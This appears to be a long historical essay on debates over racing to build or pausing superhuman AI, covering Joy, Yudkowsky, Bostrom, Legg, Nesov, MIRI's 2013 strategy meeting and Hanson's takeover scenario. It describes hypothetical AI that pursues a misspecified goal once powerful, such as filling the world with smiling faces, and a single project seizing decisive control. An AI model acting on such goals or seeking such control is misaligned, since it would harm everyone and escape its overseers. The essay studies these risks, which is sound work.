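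Replies to Joy came quickly. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, Max More, like Yudkowsky, argued that a partial ban would leave the technology to worse people, so it was "imperative to accelerate" development in open societies. He added that humans were already going extinct one by one, through aging. Even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, he wrote, that would not make it the most ethical choice, because he also valued knowledge and progress. The Extropy Institute (2000), of which he was president, sent his case to the press and complained that Joy "would have us give up our future".

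Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, objected that people are bad at judging consequences. In excerpts in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he pointed out that even now nobody can say whether cars have been good or bad for society, and asked how anyone could decide in advance which technologies to forgo. But if people can't foresee a technology's consequences, they also can't know that it is safe to develop.

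The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had helped alarm Joy, took a middle position in *Promise and Peril* (2000). He agreed that the dangers were real but shared the fear that abandoning whole fields would leave the expertise to terrorists. He supported narrower restrictions, such as a ban on building machines that can replicate in a natural environment, and regulatory oversight. As reassurance, he estimated that computer viruses did much less than a thousandth as much harm as computers did good, and he argued that society would respond far more forcefully to something lethal. But people learned to control computer viruses by surviving repeated outbreaks, and they could not learn that way from a machine whose first escape was fatal.

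Yudkowsky's reply, in *Creating Friendly AI*, began with Joy's use of the word "we". If humanity were united enough to give up AI, he wrote, it could end world hunger more easily. Keeping a technology such as cloning rare might limit its effects, but building a single AI capable of transforming the world would be enough to transform it. If the United States and most other countries banned AI, he argued, computers would keep improving, and AI would come within reach of a defiant government, then a faction, then "a lone hacker in a basement". For now, the most capable AI systems need huge data centers, which are much easier to find than a computer in a basement, so the early part of that sequence has lasted a long time.

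He wanted to see humanity give up nuclear weapons first, as a test of whether it could give up computing technology. Joy had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons, partly to build a habit of relinquishment, but nobody had done it.

Yudkowsky also thought that fear leads people to choose badly between risks, so that they might prefer a 95 percent chance of facing a 90 percent risk of extinction, with a 5 percent chance of avoiding all risk, to a certain 20 percent risk. The first option carries an 85.5 percent chance of extinction, more than four times as much as the second. On those figures, relinquishment would need about a 78 percent chance of working to be the better choice. The comparison is sound, but he picked the 20 percent as an illustration, and the argument depends heavily on whether building an AI quickly is that safe.

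### Why he did not want his own design made law

Although Yudkowsky had a theory of safe AI, he did not want governments to require it. Every proposal he had heard for a compulsory safety feature involved something "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", in the style of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He expected Congress to choose such rules and to regard an AI's ability to revise itself, on which his own design relied, as a loophole.

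Good rules would be hard to enforce too. An inspector could check whether a project had included a particular feature, but not whether the programmers had avoided fooling themselves about their reasons. He compared this with a law requiring modular code, which might force a programmer who did not understand modularity to write code that only looked modular. He preferred informal pressure from people who could judge how well a project was doing.

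He did not want a board of eminent scientists either. He thought it could help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and that it would impose its ideas on all the others. He preferred to trust the process by which "the smartest researchers have the most advanced projects".

That trust is hard to reconcile with the race argument, which assumes that careless rivals will skip safety to save time. A brilliant team may understand safety well and still do the same. And if the leading projects are the most likely to be careful, there is less reason to try to beat them.

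### Bostrom on the order of arrival

Nick Bostrom presented a paper on threats to human survival at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001 and published it in 2002. He thanked Bill Joy and Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, for their help. Yudkowsky cited the paper in *Creating Friendly AI* and noted that "badly programmed superintelligence" was fourth among the eleven possible sudden extinctions that Bostrom had listed in order of probability.

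In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom agreed that nobody could fully enforce a ban on a commercially valuable technology. A few breaches of a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals might not matter, but one breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could be fatal. He thought people had more influence over the order in which technologies arrive than over whether they arrive. He argued for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy he called differential technological development.

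He counted superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. It could advise governments and develop nanotechnology quickly enough to shorten the time between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defenses. Nanotechnology would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence. His main exception was that nanotechnology might be better first if it was important to reach superintelligence by uploading rather than by AI, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

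Superintelligence had dangers too, but Bostrom wrote that "we will have to face" them "at some point no matter what". This argument is conclusive only if the danger stays the same however long people prepare for it. Yudkowsky made the same assumption at the end of his book, where he wrote that people would face the risk whether the first transhuman lived "tomorrow or in a million years".

Bostrom was much more willing than Yudkowsky to use government power. He proposed that a coalition of states limit the use of assemblers until defenses were ready, and that it force unwilling countries to comply, by a preemptive attack if necessary. He also wanted better surveillance, partly because it would make regulation easier to enforce. He evidently thought states could hold back one extremely dangerous technology for a while, but he did not suggest they try this with AI.

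### Speed against safety in numbers

None of these writers put the trade-off between speed and safety into a formula, but a simple reconstruction helps to show where they disagreed. It adapts the earlier sum for joining the race, which kept the team's safety fixed, to allow for the possibility that hurrying makes the team's AI less safe. Let *p* now be a team's chance of finishing first, *q* the chance that its AI is safe, and *c* the chance that a rival's AI is safe. Without the team, the first AI is safe with probability *c*. As before, the team's entry adds a gain to that probability, here *p*(*q* − *c*), so hurrying is better when the gain is larger for the fast plan than for the slow one. The table uses invented numbers, with *c* at 0.05 throughout.

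| Plan | *p* | *q* | *p*(*q* − *c*) | Chance the first AI is safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.075 | 12.5% |
| Fast | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.125 | 17.5% |
| Fast, with less safety | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 7.5% |
| Almost as fast, with cheap safety | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.3375 | 38.75% |

The fast plan beats the slow one as long as its *q* is above 0.2. A cautious person should therefore hurry if *q* is 0.3 but not if it is 0.1, and nobody in 2001 could have estimated the safety of an AI that did not exist precisely enough to tell those values apart. Yudkowsky avoided the dilemma by believing that the last row was the true case, where adding Friendliness takes so little time that the team can have nearly all the speed and nearly all the safety.

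A low opinion of rivals also favors speed. If *c* rises above 0.175, the slow plan becomes better than the fast one, because losing the race is no longer so bad. Any success the institute had in persuading other projects to adopt Friendly AI would have weakened its own reason to hurry.

The model leaves out a universal halt, which Joy wanted. Suppose that a successful campaign for a halt would give researchers time to build an AI with an 80 percent chance of being safe. If a failed campaign left the team with the slow plan, the campaign would need only about a 7 percent chance of success to be better than hurrying. If failure handed the race to a careless rival, as Yudkowsky feared, it would need about 17 percent. Both figures are far below the 78 percent in his example, because the fast plan here has an 82.5 percent chance of disaster and he had assumed 20. Yudkowsky called global relinquishment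 "implausible to the point of impossibility", and More thought its chance was practically zero. If they were right, hurrying is still better, but a team with a dangerous fast plan can justify hurrying only if a halt is very unlikely.

### What a plain accelerationist would have done

Yudkowsky and More had different reasons for speed. Yudkowsky cared about the odds of survival and would have had to change his policy if slowing down improved them, while More might not have. A difference is harder to find in what the institute did between 2000 and 2002. Its actions can usefully be compared with those of a plain accelerationist, someone who wants a Singularity as soon as possible and does not mind whose AI brings it about.

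Yudkowsky and Kurzweil differed little on regulation. Both would have opposed it, though Yudkowsky was less willing to accept government oversight than Kurzweil, who was known as a technology optimist.

The institute's fundraising was only slightly more distinctive. Yudkowsky described its strategy as "selective support", meaning picking the technology you like and trying to accelerate it. An accelerationist would also have raised money for AI, but would have had little reason to choose a new nonprofit with a theory of Friendliness over groups already building AI.

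The difference is clearer in outreach and recruitment. The institute published guidelines on Friendly AI in June 2001 and urged other projects to take on the extra work, which a plain accelerationist would have considered a distraction. By late 2002 it had a volunteer coordinator and a volunteer mailing list. But it was also looking for people to build its own AI. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told supporters that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and he hoped to attract them by writing a book about rationality.

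The institute wrote very little AI code. In July 2001 it announced work on Flare, a programming language meant to help build a superhuman AI, and cancelled it in 2003. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of a Wikipedia article, links the cancellation to a shift in focus toward Friendly AI. In these years the institute mainly produced documents, including an April 2002 draft paper by Yudkowsky on the organization of general intelligence. An accelerationist who expected to finish around 2008 would have been hiring programmers and writing software.

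The institute's decision to drop a programming language and work on Friendliness is the best evidence that concern for safety changed what it did, since someone who cared only about speed would not have made that choice. But the evidence is not very strong. The founders had not given up on building the AI themselves and were still short of people to do it, so they may have written so little code because they could not write more. Whatever they intended, they can hardly have brought AI much closer by 2002.

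Outsiders found the combination confusing. In a comment on Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* (2006), a reader told Michael Anissimov, the institute's advocacy director, that the institute's members dreaded the Singularity yet spent a great deal of energy on accelerating it. The reader understood that a careful group might need to get there before a careless one. But if the Singularity was more likely than not to be a disaster, the reader asked, "why hasten its arrival?"

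*Why Work Toward the Singularity*, a 2002 introductory essay on the Singularity Institute's website, gave part of the institute's mission as making the Singularity come sooner, so as to "hasten its human benefits". That reason is plainly accelerationist, since it would apply even if there were no rivals and no danger. The sentence was still on the site years later, when a reader asked about it and the institute replied that it was out of date. By 2011 the institute had a mission statement about ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society", which no longer mentioned acceleration.

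## Yudkowsky's change of mind and the quarrel with AGI builders, 2002–2009

By his own account, Yudkowsky stopped arguing for speed in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, posted on September 30, 2008, he described working out what the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have done. He concluded that the risk he had wanted to take would have killed everyone, including him. He had already been writing about Friendly AI for two years by late 2002, but had still been in a hurry to build it.

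The date of Yudkowsky's change of mind is approximate. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, an essay from the same series, he wrote that he was not sure of the order of events or even the year, and that people who had been there had already corrected him once. If he had to pick a moment, it was when he fully understood the idea of an optimization process, meaning anything that reliably steers the world toward particular results. Natural selection is one, and it has no morals. If a superintelligence was another, he could no longer count on its intelligence to make it good. In a 2008 comment he wrote that the change came less than four months after he finished a paper on general intelligence. If he meant the draft of April 2002, he changed his mind that summer.

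### Why he stopped

Yudkowsky had once used the race argument himself. He thought AGI builders found it so persuasive because they could easily picture a rival's success in the newspapers, or their own company running out of money, but could not as vividly picture making a mistake that killed six billion people. He admitted that it was unsafe to say what other people were thinking, but the explanation fits his own history, since he had once kept his plan for AI and changed only his reason for it. It does not refute the race argument, though, because people can believe a sound argument for bad reasons.

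His main objection to the race argument was that a team must be good enough to solve the problem, not just better than its rivals. He now saw that he was "not being graded on a curve", and that even the most careful project in the world might build something that killed everyone. In the earlier calculation, the value of entering the race depended on how much safer the team's AI was than a rival's. If both AIs are almost certain to be fatal, raising the team's chance of winning gains almost nothing.

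Yudkowsky had allowed for a fundamental mistake and argued that the risk was worth taking, but he had judged the size of that risk with the same poor understanding that produced the mistake. "If you do not know the rules, you cannot model the penalty of ignorance," he wrote. In 1999, for example, he had given a superintelligence even odds of treating people well, with no theory of what would make it do so. When he tried to explain to other AGI builders how few possible designs would work, they asked how he could be so sure that they would not win the lottery.

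He decided that he should have said, "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He wrote that the many clever arguments for stepping on ground that may hide a landmine sound much less clever to someone who has looked at the spot and seen the explosion.

This is a good argument against trusting a number that nobody can support. But ignorance alone does not show that there is danger, and Yudkowsky's readers had only his word for the dangers he had seen. The rule also treats stopping as an option. In 2000 he had believed that stopping would be fatal, because somebody else would start a nanowar or launch an AI. To make the case for stopping to someone who still believed this, he had to show that going ahead half-prepared would not help.

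Stopping also hurt a researcher's reputation. Yudkowsky complained that people at AGI conferences respected those who had code, or would have it once funded, but had no category for someone who meant to build an AGI and was still trying to work out how. Ben Goertzel replied that this was called theoretical AI research and that plenty of academics did it. He wrote that he was glad there were both theorists and builders, and that if a practical project such as his own OpenCog Prime made the breakthrough, people like Yudkowsky would be well placed to advise on the next steps. Yudkowsky answered that the theorists he knew of no longer expected to write an AGI at the end of their work.

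Another commenter, Samantha Atkins, asked whether he was holding out for 100 percent certainty, which no human could reach. He said he was not, but he wanted a precise statement of what Friendliness meant and a mathematical proof, probably computer-assisted, that the AI had this property when it started, assuming the computer chip worked properly. He also wanted a theory of how an AI should reason about changing itself, including what it had to prove before each change. Someone else suggested 99.9 or 99.99 percent as cutoffs, but he did not choose a figure. He wrote that anything less than his standard was not demanding enough "to cause you to actually think about the problem".

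### Legg and Nesov

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, gave the most direct reply beneath *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. As he understood it, Yudkowsky wanted to find an extremely robust solution to Friendliness before building a powerful AGI. Legg thought that anyone who tried this without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also thought that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that insisted on solving it first was unlikely to win.

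Yudkowsky rejected the division into two jobs. He wrote that the problems of Friendly AI were AGI problems with large parts of the space of solutions crossed out as unstable. "Do the right thing" was the whole AI, he argued, not a module that programmers could add. Legg said this did not change his point. He argued that the institute's work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity, because the institute was one small group among many, trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods.

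Legg had the stronger argument in this exchange. In 2001 Yudkowsky had thought a careful team could keep up because Friendliness would add at most a tenth to the work. If Friendliness is the whole AI, nobody can estimate separately how much work it adds. Yudkowsky wrote of the schedule, "Don't have enough time? Too bad," and offered no new estimate.

Vladimir Nesov, another regular commenter, argued more strongly for stopping. He wrote that speed is useless to a team that doesn't know its plan will end well. He was willing to let researchers think about AGI designs to learn from them, as they might study statistics or neuroscience, but he did not want them to try to build an AGI.

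Legg replied that doing better than the competition might not be very hard. Most AI researchers he talked to thought concern about AGI safety was nuts, including some who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. If somebody was going to switch on such a machine, he preferred one that would "only probably" kill everyone to one that almost certainly would. His policy was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", because that was probably the one that mattered.

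Nesov compared a partly safe AI to a partly known encryption key. If you have found the first 100 bits of a 150-bit key, finding another 10 at the last minute does not help unless you can also find the remaining 40. Nesov did not calculate the odds, but they support his point. The extra 10 bits raise the chance of guessing the rest from about one in a quadrillion to about one in a trillion, a thousandfold improvement that still leaves almost no chance of success.

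He did not demand certainty either. If a team knew that its plan had a 1 percent chance of success, he counted the plan as a Friendly AI design, though perhaps not a very good one, and thought the team should use it if doom was otherwise 99.9 percent likely. Legg could have agreed with that, but they disagreed about whether anyone would ever be in that position. Nesov thought a team that understood the problem well enough to have a real 1 percent chance could probably become more than 99 percent sure, barring surprises from the outside world. He thought a team that did not understand it had practically no chance, whatever its members felt about their odds.

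Legg asked for a concrete case in which it would be wrong to maximize the safety of the first powerful AGI. Nesov did not give one. He said he had no objection if "working on safety" meant halting the launch and developing a Friendly AI from that design. He also suggested that people who cared about Friendliness might convince the leading project of the danger and get its permission to do the work, which would take that project out of the race. But he thought they would have achieved nothing if they had only a month and no workable plan at the end of it.

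### Ignoring the competition

Yudkowsky went further than Nesov. He told Legg that researchers had to forget their rivals and the time pressure before they could see "what the problem itself is asking of you". He granted that a person should in theory be able to think about the race and the problem at once, but thought that nobody could in practice.

A strategy for humanity has to take rivals into account, even though a researcher who keeps checking how much time is left may well settle for a solution that fits the time. A commenter called Yvain put the case for the race well, arguing that an AI Yudkowsky wrote today, with his incomplete theory, would already be more likely to be Friendly than one from a competitor who had never considered the matter. Yudkowsky should therefore continue his research until the last moment at which he could still win, and then go at full speed. Since Yudkowsky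 apparently had no plans to stop until he was satisfied, Yvain concluded that he must have a lot of contempt for his competitors.

Yudkowsky's reply shows that Yvain was right about the contempt. He wrote that there was "an upper bound on how smart you can be" while still charging straight toward an unfriendly AI, and he placed himself in 2000 near that limit in both intelligence and knowledge. He thought anyone much smarter would see the danger and slow down, while anyone less smart would waste years on vague and sloppy methods. He hoped that nobody with enough intelligence and knowledge to succeed would stay careless for long, and called this the last thread on which everyone's doom hung.

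Yudkowsky's plan therefore still depended on a forecast that his rivals would fail or convert, and he admitted that he was generalizing from one case, his own. A later commenter, William Quixote, pointed out that intelligent people can have different values, and gave the example of oil executives, who are capable but seem willing to impose large risks on others. Institutions can also push decent people into serving the institution's goals. Legg's career does not support the forecast either. He understood that a superintelligent machine might kill everyone and had read Yudkowsky's reasons for stopping, but he went on to co-found a company to build one.

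In a comment on the same post, Carl Shulman considered the argument that a team that believes its competitor is even more reckless or confused should cut back on some precautions to improve its chance of finishing first. He wrote that this argument "is not wrong, arms races are nasty", but that it goes wrong when people use it in a biased way. Such bias could easily arise, because each team knows its own good intentions in detail, hears about its rivals' work secondhand, and already wants to conclude that it should hurry. Shulman did not say how to correct for this, but a team could start by asking whether its competitor would find the same argument just as convincing.

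### Does a little safety help?

Yudkowsky compared the problem to a "sheer blank wall" that a project either gets over or does not. Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter who returned to the thread about two years later, disagreed. He expected a range of outcomes, in which future civilizations might preserve more or less of today's information and be more or less likely to keep some humans around out of historical interest. He cited a 2008 survey that apparently put the risk of hitting such a wall before 2100 at 5 percent. He warned that treating the problem as pass or fail could do serious harm if it was not. Another commenter said there might be a thousand ways to lose, but any future containing six billion corpses was a losing one. Tyler replied that most arrangements of a 747's parts don't fly either, but that this is not very relevant when planning a flight.

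Tyler and Legg were making different claims. Tyler thought that some outcomes would be partly good. Legg could agree that everyone either lives or dies and still believe that each precaution improves the odds, just as studying helps with a pass-fail exam. A commenter on *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* took a view like Legg's, writing that people should ask whether a safeguard changes the probability of disaster, "and by how much", rather than whether it makes an AI completely safe.

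The important disagreement is therefore about how the chance of survival grows as a team does more safety work. Suppose a complete theory of Friendliness would take ten years, but the team must launch within four years to be sure of beating a careless rival, whose AI would certainly be fatal. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance the rival takes more than ten years.

If the chance of a good outcome rises in proportion to the work done, launching after four years gives a 40 percent chance, while finishing the theory gives only 10 percent. If an unfinished theory is worthless, launching early gives no chance and finishing still gives 10 percent. Someone unsure which is true should finish the theory only if they think the first is less than 25 percent likely. Even then, a good outcome is very unlikely. When Legg said the institute was unlikely to get there first, a commenter completed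 his sentence with "then we're all doomed".

Nesov expected something close to a threshold because a self-improving AI has to keep its goals through a huge number of steps, and one that slowly drifts away from them is no good to anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI rewrites itself a million times, and that each rewrite has the same independent chance of corrupting its goals.

| Chance of corruption per rewrite | Chance that the goals survive a million rewrites |
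| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 99% |

Each row represents a team ten times as careful as the one above it. The first tenfold improvement adds practically nothing to the chance of success, the next two add almost all of it, and the last adds only a little. Every bit of care helps, as Legg thought, but a team near the top of the table could work hard for years, become far more careful than its rivals, and still have too small a chance to justify racing. The numbers depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent and permanent. If the AI could notice and repair damage to its goals, as Yudkowsky had hoped in 2001, the team could succeed with much less precision.

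A commenter called homunq doubted that dangerous AI would appear suddenly. He expected researchers to build AIs with IQs of 10, then 20, then 30, and to learn at each stage how the unstable ones went wrong. He wrote that there would be many stubbed toes before anyone got the chance to make a fatal mistake. If he was right, safety could improve by trial and error, as in other engineering, and early care would not be wasted. Nick Tarleton, who defended Yudkowsky's position, asked how confident he was that a hard takeoff would not happen. This was the right question because a hard takeoff would leave no time to learn from small failures.

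A third possibility is that partial safety makes things worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, compare the world to a rock climber who is bound to fall sooner or later. Equipment that lets the climber get higher first makes the fall more deadly. Likewise, if AI is bound to fail eventually, safety measures might keep it working until it is powerful enough to do much more damage. This would be the kind of example Legg asked for, but it depends on failure being inevitable. If good equipment can get the climber to the top, the climber should use it.

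Nobody in 2008 had evidence about where real projects stood on this curve. Yudkowsky said he had worked through a handful of basic problems that looked like "automatic killers", and that AGI builders wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. He has not changed his mind about the threshold since. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, he and Nate Soares say that it does not matter who wins the race, because well-meaning builders have no way to put their good intentions into the AI. They now use this to argue that everyone should stop, whereas in 2002 he had decided only to stop himself.

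### The deaths that delay causes

In June 2009 a contributor called rwallace argued on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality that Yudkowsky had helped to start, that waiting until it is safe to proceed also has victims. *Why safety is not safe* opens in the year 3009 with a librarian travelling by horse and cart. He has read an old book about cities in the sky and wants to know what happened to the people who wrote it. No war or plague was large enough to explain their disappearance. He dies without finding out, and the human species eventually dies out too.

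rwallace's real example was China, whose ships in the early 15th century were arguably better than Europe's and sailed as far as East Africa. By the 16th century the fleets were gone for political reasons, though historians still disagree about the underlying causes. When civilizations stagnated in the past, others could carry on, but globalization may soon leave only one. So rwallace wanted technology to advance as quickly as possible while people still had a chance to settle space. He added that more than fifty million people die every year for lack of better technology, which is close to Yudkowsky's old figure of 150,000 a day. He argued that people notice violent dangers and overlook slow ones, and that this might be the most lethal of all biases.

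These are two separate harms from delay. The annual deaths are terrible, but the species survives them, and a safe AI could still arrive later. Permanent stagnation would be as final as extinction, so it is the more serious objection to waiting, but it is also much harder to show that stagnation is likely. If nobody knows why China stopped, we can't tell whether hurrying would have saved it. A society could also hold back AI while continuing with medicine, energy and spaceflight, so the example is weak evidence about this particular delay.

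Commenters argued at length about whether the world would run out of resources. One was convinced oil shortages would probably lead to social collapse, possibly within their lifetimes, and wanted someone to cobble together an AGI before then. Another put the chance that scarcity would halve income per person in many wealthy countries within fifty years at less than 1 percent. Over the seventeen years since, the second commenter's view has held up much better. The first also accused Friendly AI researchers of inventing the steering wheel before the car, arguing that no technology in history had received a complete safety system before anyone built an unsafe version. That may well be true, but humanity survived the unsafe versions of those earlier technologies.

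Yudkowsky answered rwallace with a story about the atomic bomb. Leo Szilard wanted to keep secret a measurement showing that purified graphite could be used in a reactor, and Enrico Fermi wanted to publish it. The Germans, who did not know that graphite would work, relied on heavy water, and the Allies destroyed their supply at the cost of some civilian lives. Yudkowsky said that before 2001 he would probably have sided with Fermi, because deep down he still believed that no real harm could come to someone faithfully trying to do science. The story shows that secrecy can help, though hiding one result from one wartime enemy is a much smaller task than delaying a whole technology.

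For a full reply he pointed to *Raised in Technophilia*, where he cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year but causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by keeping good drugs off the market. A reader objected that this leaves out the worthless and dangerous medicines that nobody tries to sell because they would never be approved. Yudkowsky accepted that too much caution often kills, but he objected to applying that lesson to a technology that could end everything at once. He recalled a warning from the science writer Jerry Pournelle that in space, a person who is careless in sealing a pressure suit just once will die.

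The case against delay has become more exact since then. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison of AI development to Russian roulette and prefers that of risky surgery for a fatal disease. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would let them live at the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, for an average of 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching is better than never launching when

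(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. He counts only people who already exist. In an earlier paper he had shown that very long delays could be worthwhile for someone who also cares about future generations.

The 97 percent figure compares launching now with never launching, which Yudkowsky was not proposing. Suppose that waiting ten years would make the AI completely safe. With a constant death rate that gives people 40 more years on average, about 78 percent of those alive today would live to see it. On Bostrom's other assumptions, launching today would then be better only if the risk were below about 21 percent. If an AI built on an unfinished theory is certain to kill everyone, waiting for the theory makes sense however long it takes, since launching early saves nobody.

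Bostrom also calculates that when the risk falls gradually, the best delay is in most cases a few years at most. It is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. If the risk is extreme and safety work achieves practically nothing, the best choice in his model is never to launch. Otherwise, an early launch is favored when progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and when it is very slow, because waiting hardly reduces the risk. These results assume, as Legg did, that each year of work removes some of the risk. If the work instead had to reach a threshold before it reduced the risk, several years of it might appear to achieve nothing just before it succeeded.

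In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky describes himself as a former accelerationist and calls "now or never" a false choice. He and Soares write that delay would mean more deaths, except that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people". They recommend that anyone worried about those deaths put more effort into medical research, narrow AI tools for it, and preserving the brains of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Brain preservation is unlikely to work, and none of these measures does much to answer the objection that the world might stagnate. But if the threshold is real, the measures don't need to work very well to save more people than a rushed superintelligence would.

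### What he still meant to do

Yudkowsky kept part of the race argument. He still thought that somebody would build a smarter-than-human AI, that the first one would settle the outcome, and that a careless one would be fatal. But he gave up the belief that a careful team could go at nearly full speed. On December 9, 2002, in a message that a commenter later quoted back to him, he wrote that he wanted organizations to work on human intelligence enhancement, and would offer them his ideas if somebody paid at least $100 million a year and solved the legal problems with drug regulators. Since nobody was doing that, he was sticking with AI. "Moore's Law goes on ticking," he wrote, though he later told Legg to forget about the clock.

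He was still looking for programmers the following spring, and he continued to work on what a Friendly AI should do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) updated the part of his theory that described the goal. Roughly, the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, and act on that. He joked that the document would go out of date in late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and later added a note that it had taken two days.

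In 2008 a reader asked Yudkowsky how much his past failures had affected his confidence. He replied that confidence was easy to express and that people should look at what he did instead. The failures had kept him from writing any code "as yet". He had spent the time on better theories and, more recently, on preparing in case someone else had to take over from him.

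## The institute's plan to build Friendly AI itself, its critics and its end, 2004–2025

After 2002 Yudkowsky was no longer in a hurry, but he still wanted the Singularity Institute to build a Friendly AI. In a video that was online by 2011, he said his job was to work out how to build one and then to "go and actually build one". The institute's founders had started from the idea that someone had to build a Friendly AI and that "'Someone' is us", but the institute also tried to interest other people in the problem.

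Wei Dai, a programmer who had opposed the plan since 2004, reopened the argument in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). He then used an AI search tool to trace the later versions of the institute's official purpose. In 2007 the purpose became "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence". By 2010 it was to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, which did not require the institute to build one, and otherwise to improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology.

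In early 2013 Yudkowsky and the executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, compromised on new wording for the bylaws. MIRI would do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". In MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), Muehlhauser explained that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, or an equivalent group, creating the AI. Muehlhauser was less sure that MIRI should try, and hoped it would not have to. He added that few people thought a nonprofit research organization had much chance of being first. But he worried that the world's elites would ignore the problem until AI was only a few decades away, which would leave too little time to develop the mathematics.

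Muehlhauser also identified the weakest step in the case for MIRI's work, the claim that Friendly AI research was the best way to influence how machine intelligence turns out. He found it fairly easy to argue that the future depends heavily on that outcome, but he was much less sure of this claim, which he thought people had examined the least. Better forecasting, strategy research or the spread of rationality might do more.

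In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI described its main work from about 2006 to 2012 as starting communities concerned with rationality and threats to human survival. From 2013 it concentrated on a mathematical program called Agent Foundations. On a page for donors, MIRI (2014) estimated that perhaps fewer than five people in the world were doing Friendly AI research full-time. At least for Yudkowsky, all this work was supposed to lead to building a Friendly AI, but nobody had started building one.

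### The meeting of October 2013

On October 27, 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with three people who had doubts about it: Holden Karnofsky, co-CEO of GiveWell, which evaluates charities; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a biophysics researcher at Stanford who later co-founded Anthropic. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky begins by admitting that the three often complain to one another that MIRI's strategy is bad without really knowing what MIRI is doing or why.

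Yudkowsky answered that civilization was not handling the problem and that he did not expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it". In 2001 the institute had hoped to persuade other projects to adopt its methods. He now had little hope of handing some AGI project results thirty years later that would make its AI safe, because he thought the builders would need to have worked with safety in mind from the start. He thought the AI had to come from a project far more worried than any he could see, though not necessarily from "MIRI's basement".

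He had also revised his 2001 estimate that Friendliness would add at most a tenth to the work. He still thought getting the AI's goals right was about 10 percent of the work, but the other 90 percent was building the rest of the AI so carefully that those goals would keep working as it improved itself. A rival could skip most of that care, so the careful team's disadvantage was now much larger than a tenth.

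This also made secrecy more important, because if most of the work on a Friendly AI is work on AI in general, a rival can use it to build an unfriendly one. Muehlhauser suggested that his real disagreement with the visitors was over whether researchers could tackle most of the problem in public without somebody using what they published to build an AGI.

Steinhardt doubted that safety had to be built into an AI from the beginning. He thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later they could add it to someone else's AI. Karnofsky thought that many of the hardest problems, if they turned out to matter, would be easier to solve later with more advanced AI tools. Yudkowsky replied that by then it might be too late, and that tools good enough to help might not be safe.

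They also disagreed about how dangerous a careless project would be. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that makes people happy only because it is trying to make them smile and has no other way to do it. Once it becomes powerful enough to fill the world with smiling faces, it does that instead. Ten thousand successful trials would not have warned anyone, because the AI was less powerful during them. Amodei thought it strange that a machine would understand in detail what makes people smile and yet have such an absurdly crude goal. Yudkowsky said that the AI understood the difference between smiles and happiness perfectly well, and that the programmers had misunderstood what it was doing.

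Steinhardt and Amodei thought this kind of failure implausible, according to a summary that MIRI (2014) published with the participants' agreement. If they were right, an ordinary commercial AI might turn out reasonably safe, and MIRI had much less reason to build its own. Yudkowsky showed that an AI can understand people and still have the wrong goal, but none of the participants had evidence about how often ordinary training would produce such an AI.

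Near the end they argued about whether governments would listen. Karnofsky thought that once people said a technology had military or national security implications, it was "not that hard to get powerful people to back you up". Amodei pointed out that NASA took asteroids seriously, and he believed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. Yudkowsky ranked dangers by how easily officials could understand them: asteroids first, then global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and finally Friendly AI. He put the limit of what they could understand somewhere between viruses and nanotechnology.

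That judgment supported the plan to build, since people who could not understand the problem could not help much with it. Ten years later, the judgment looked wrong. In its 2024 update, MIRI reported that policymakers and the public had been more receptive than it expected. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, had attended a US Senate forum where the majority leader began by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday. Karnofsky and Amodei were right that officials could be made to pay attention, though getting them to agree to stop would take much more.

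### Could one project decide the future?

The plan made sense only if a single project could get far enough ahead to settle the outcome. Robin Hanson, an economist who had been on the Extropian list, challenged this assumption in a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, which the two later collected as a book. He began with an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools help people make other tools, which may then improve the first ones, and occasionally a group of tools improves together very quickly. UberTool's founders believe they have found such a group. They plan to keep the improvements to themselves, using each one to make the next, until their costs are so low that they can take over most of the world's industries.

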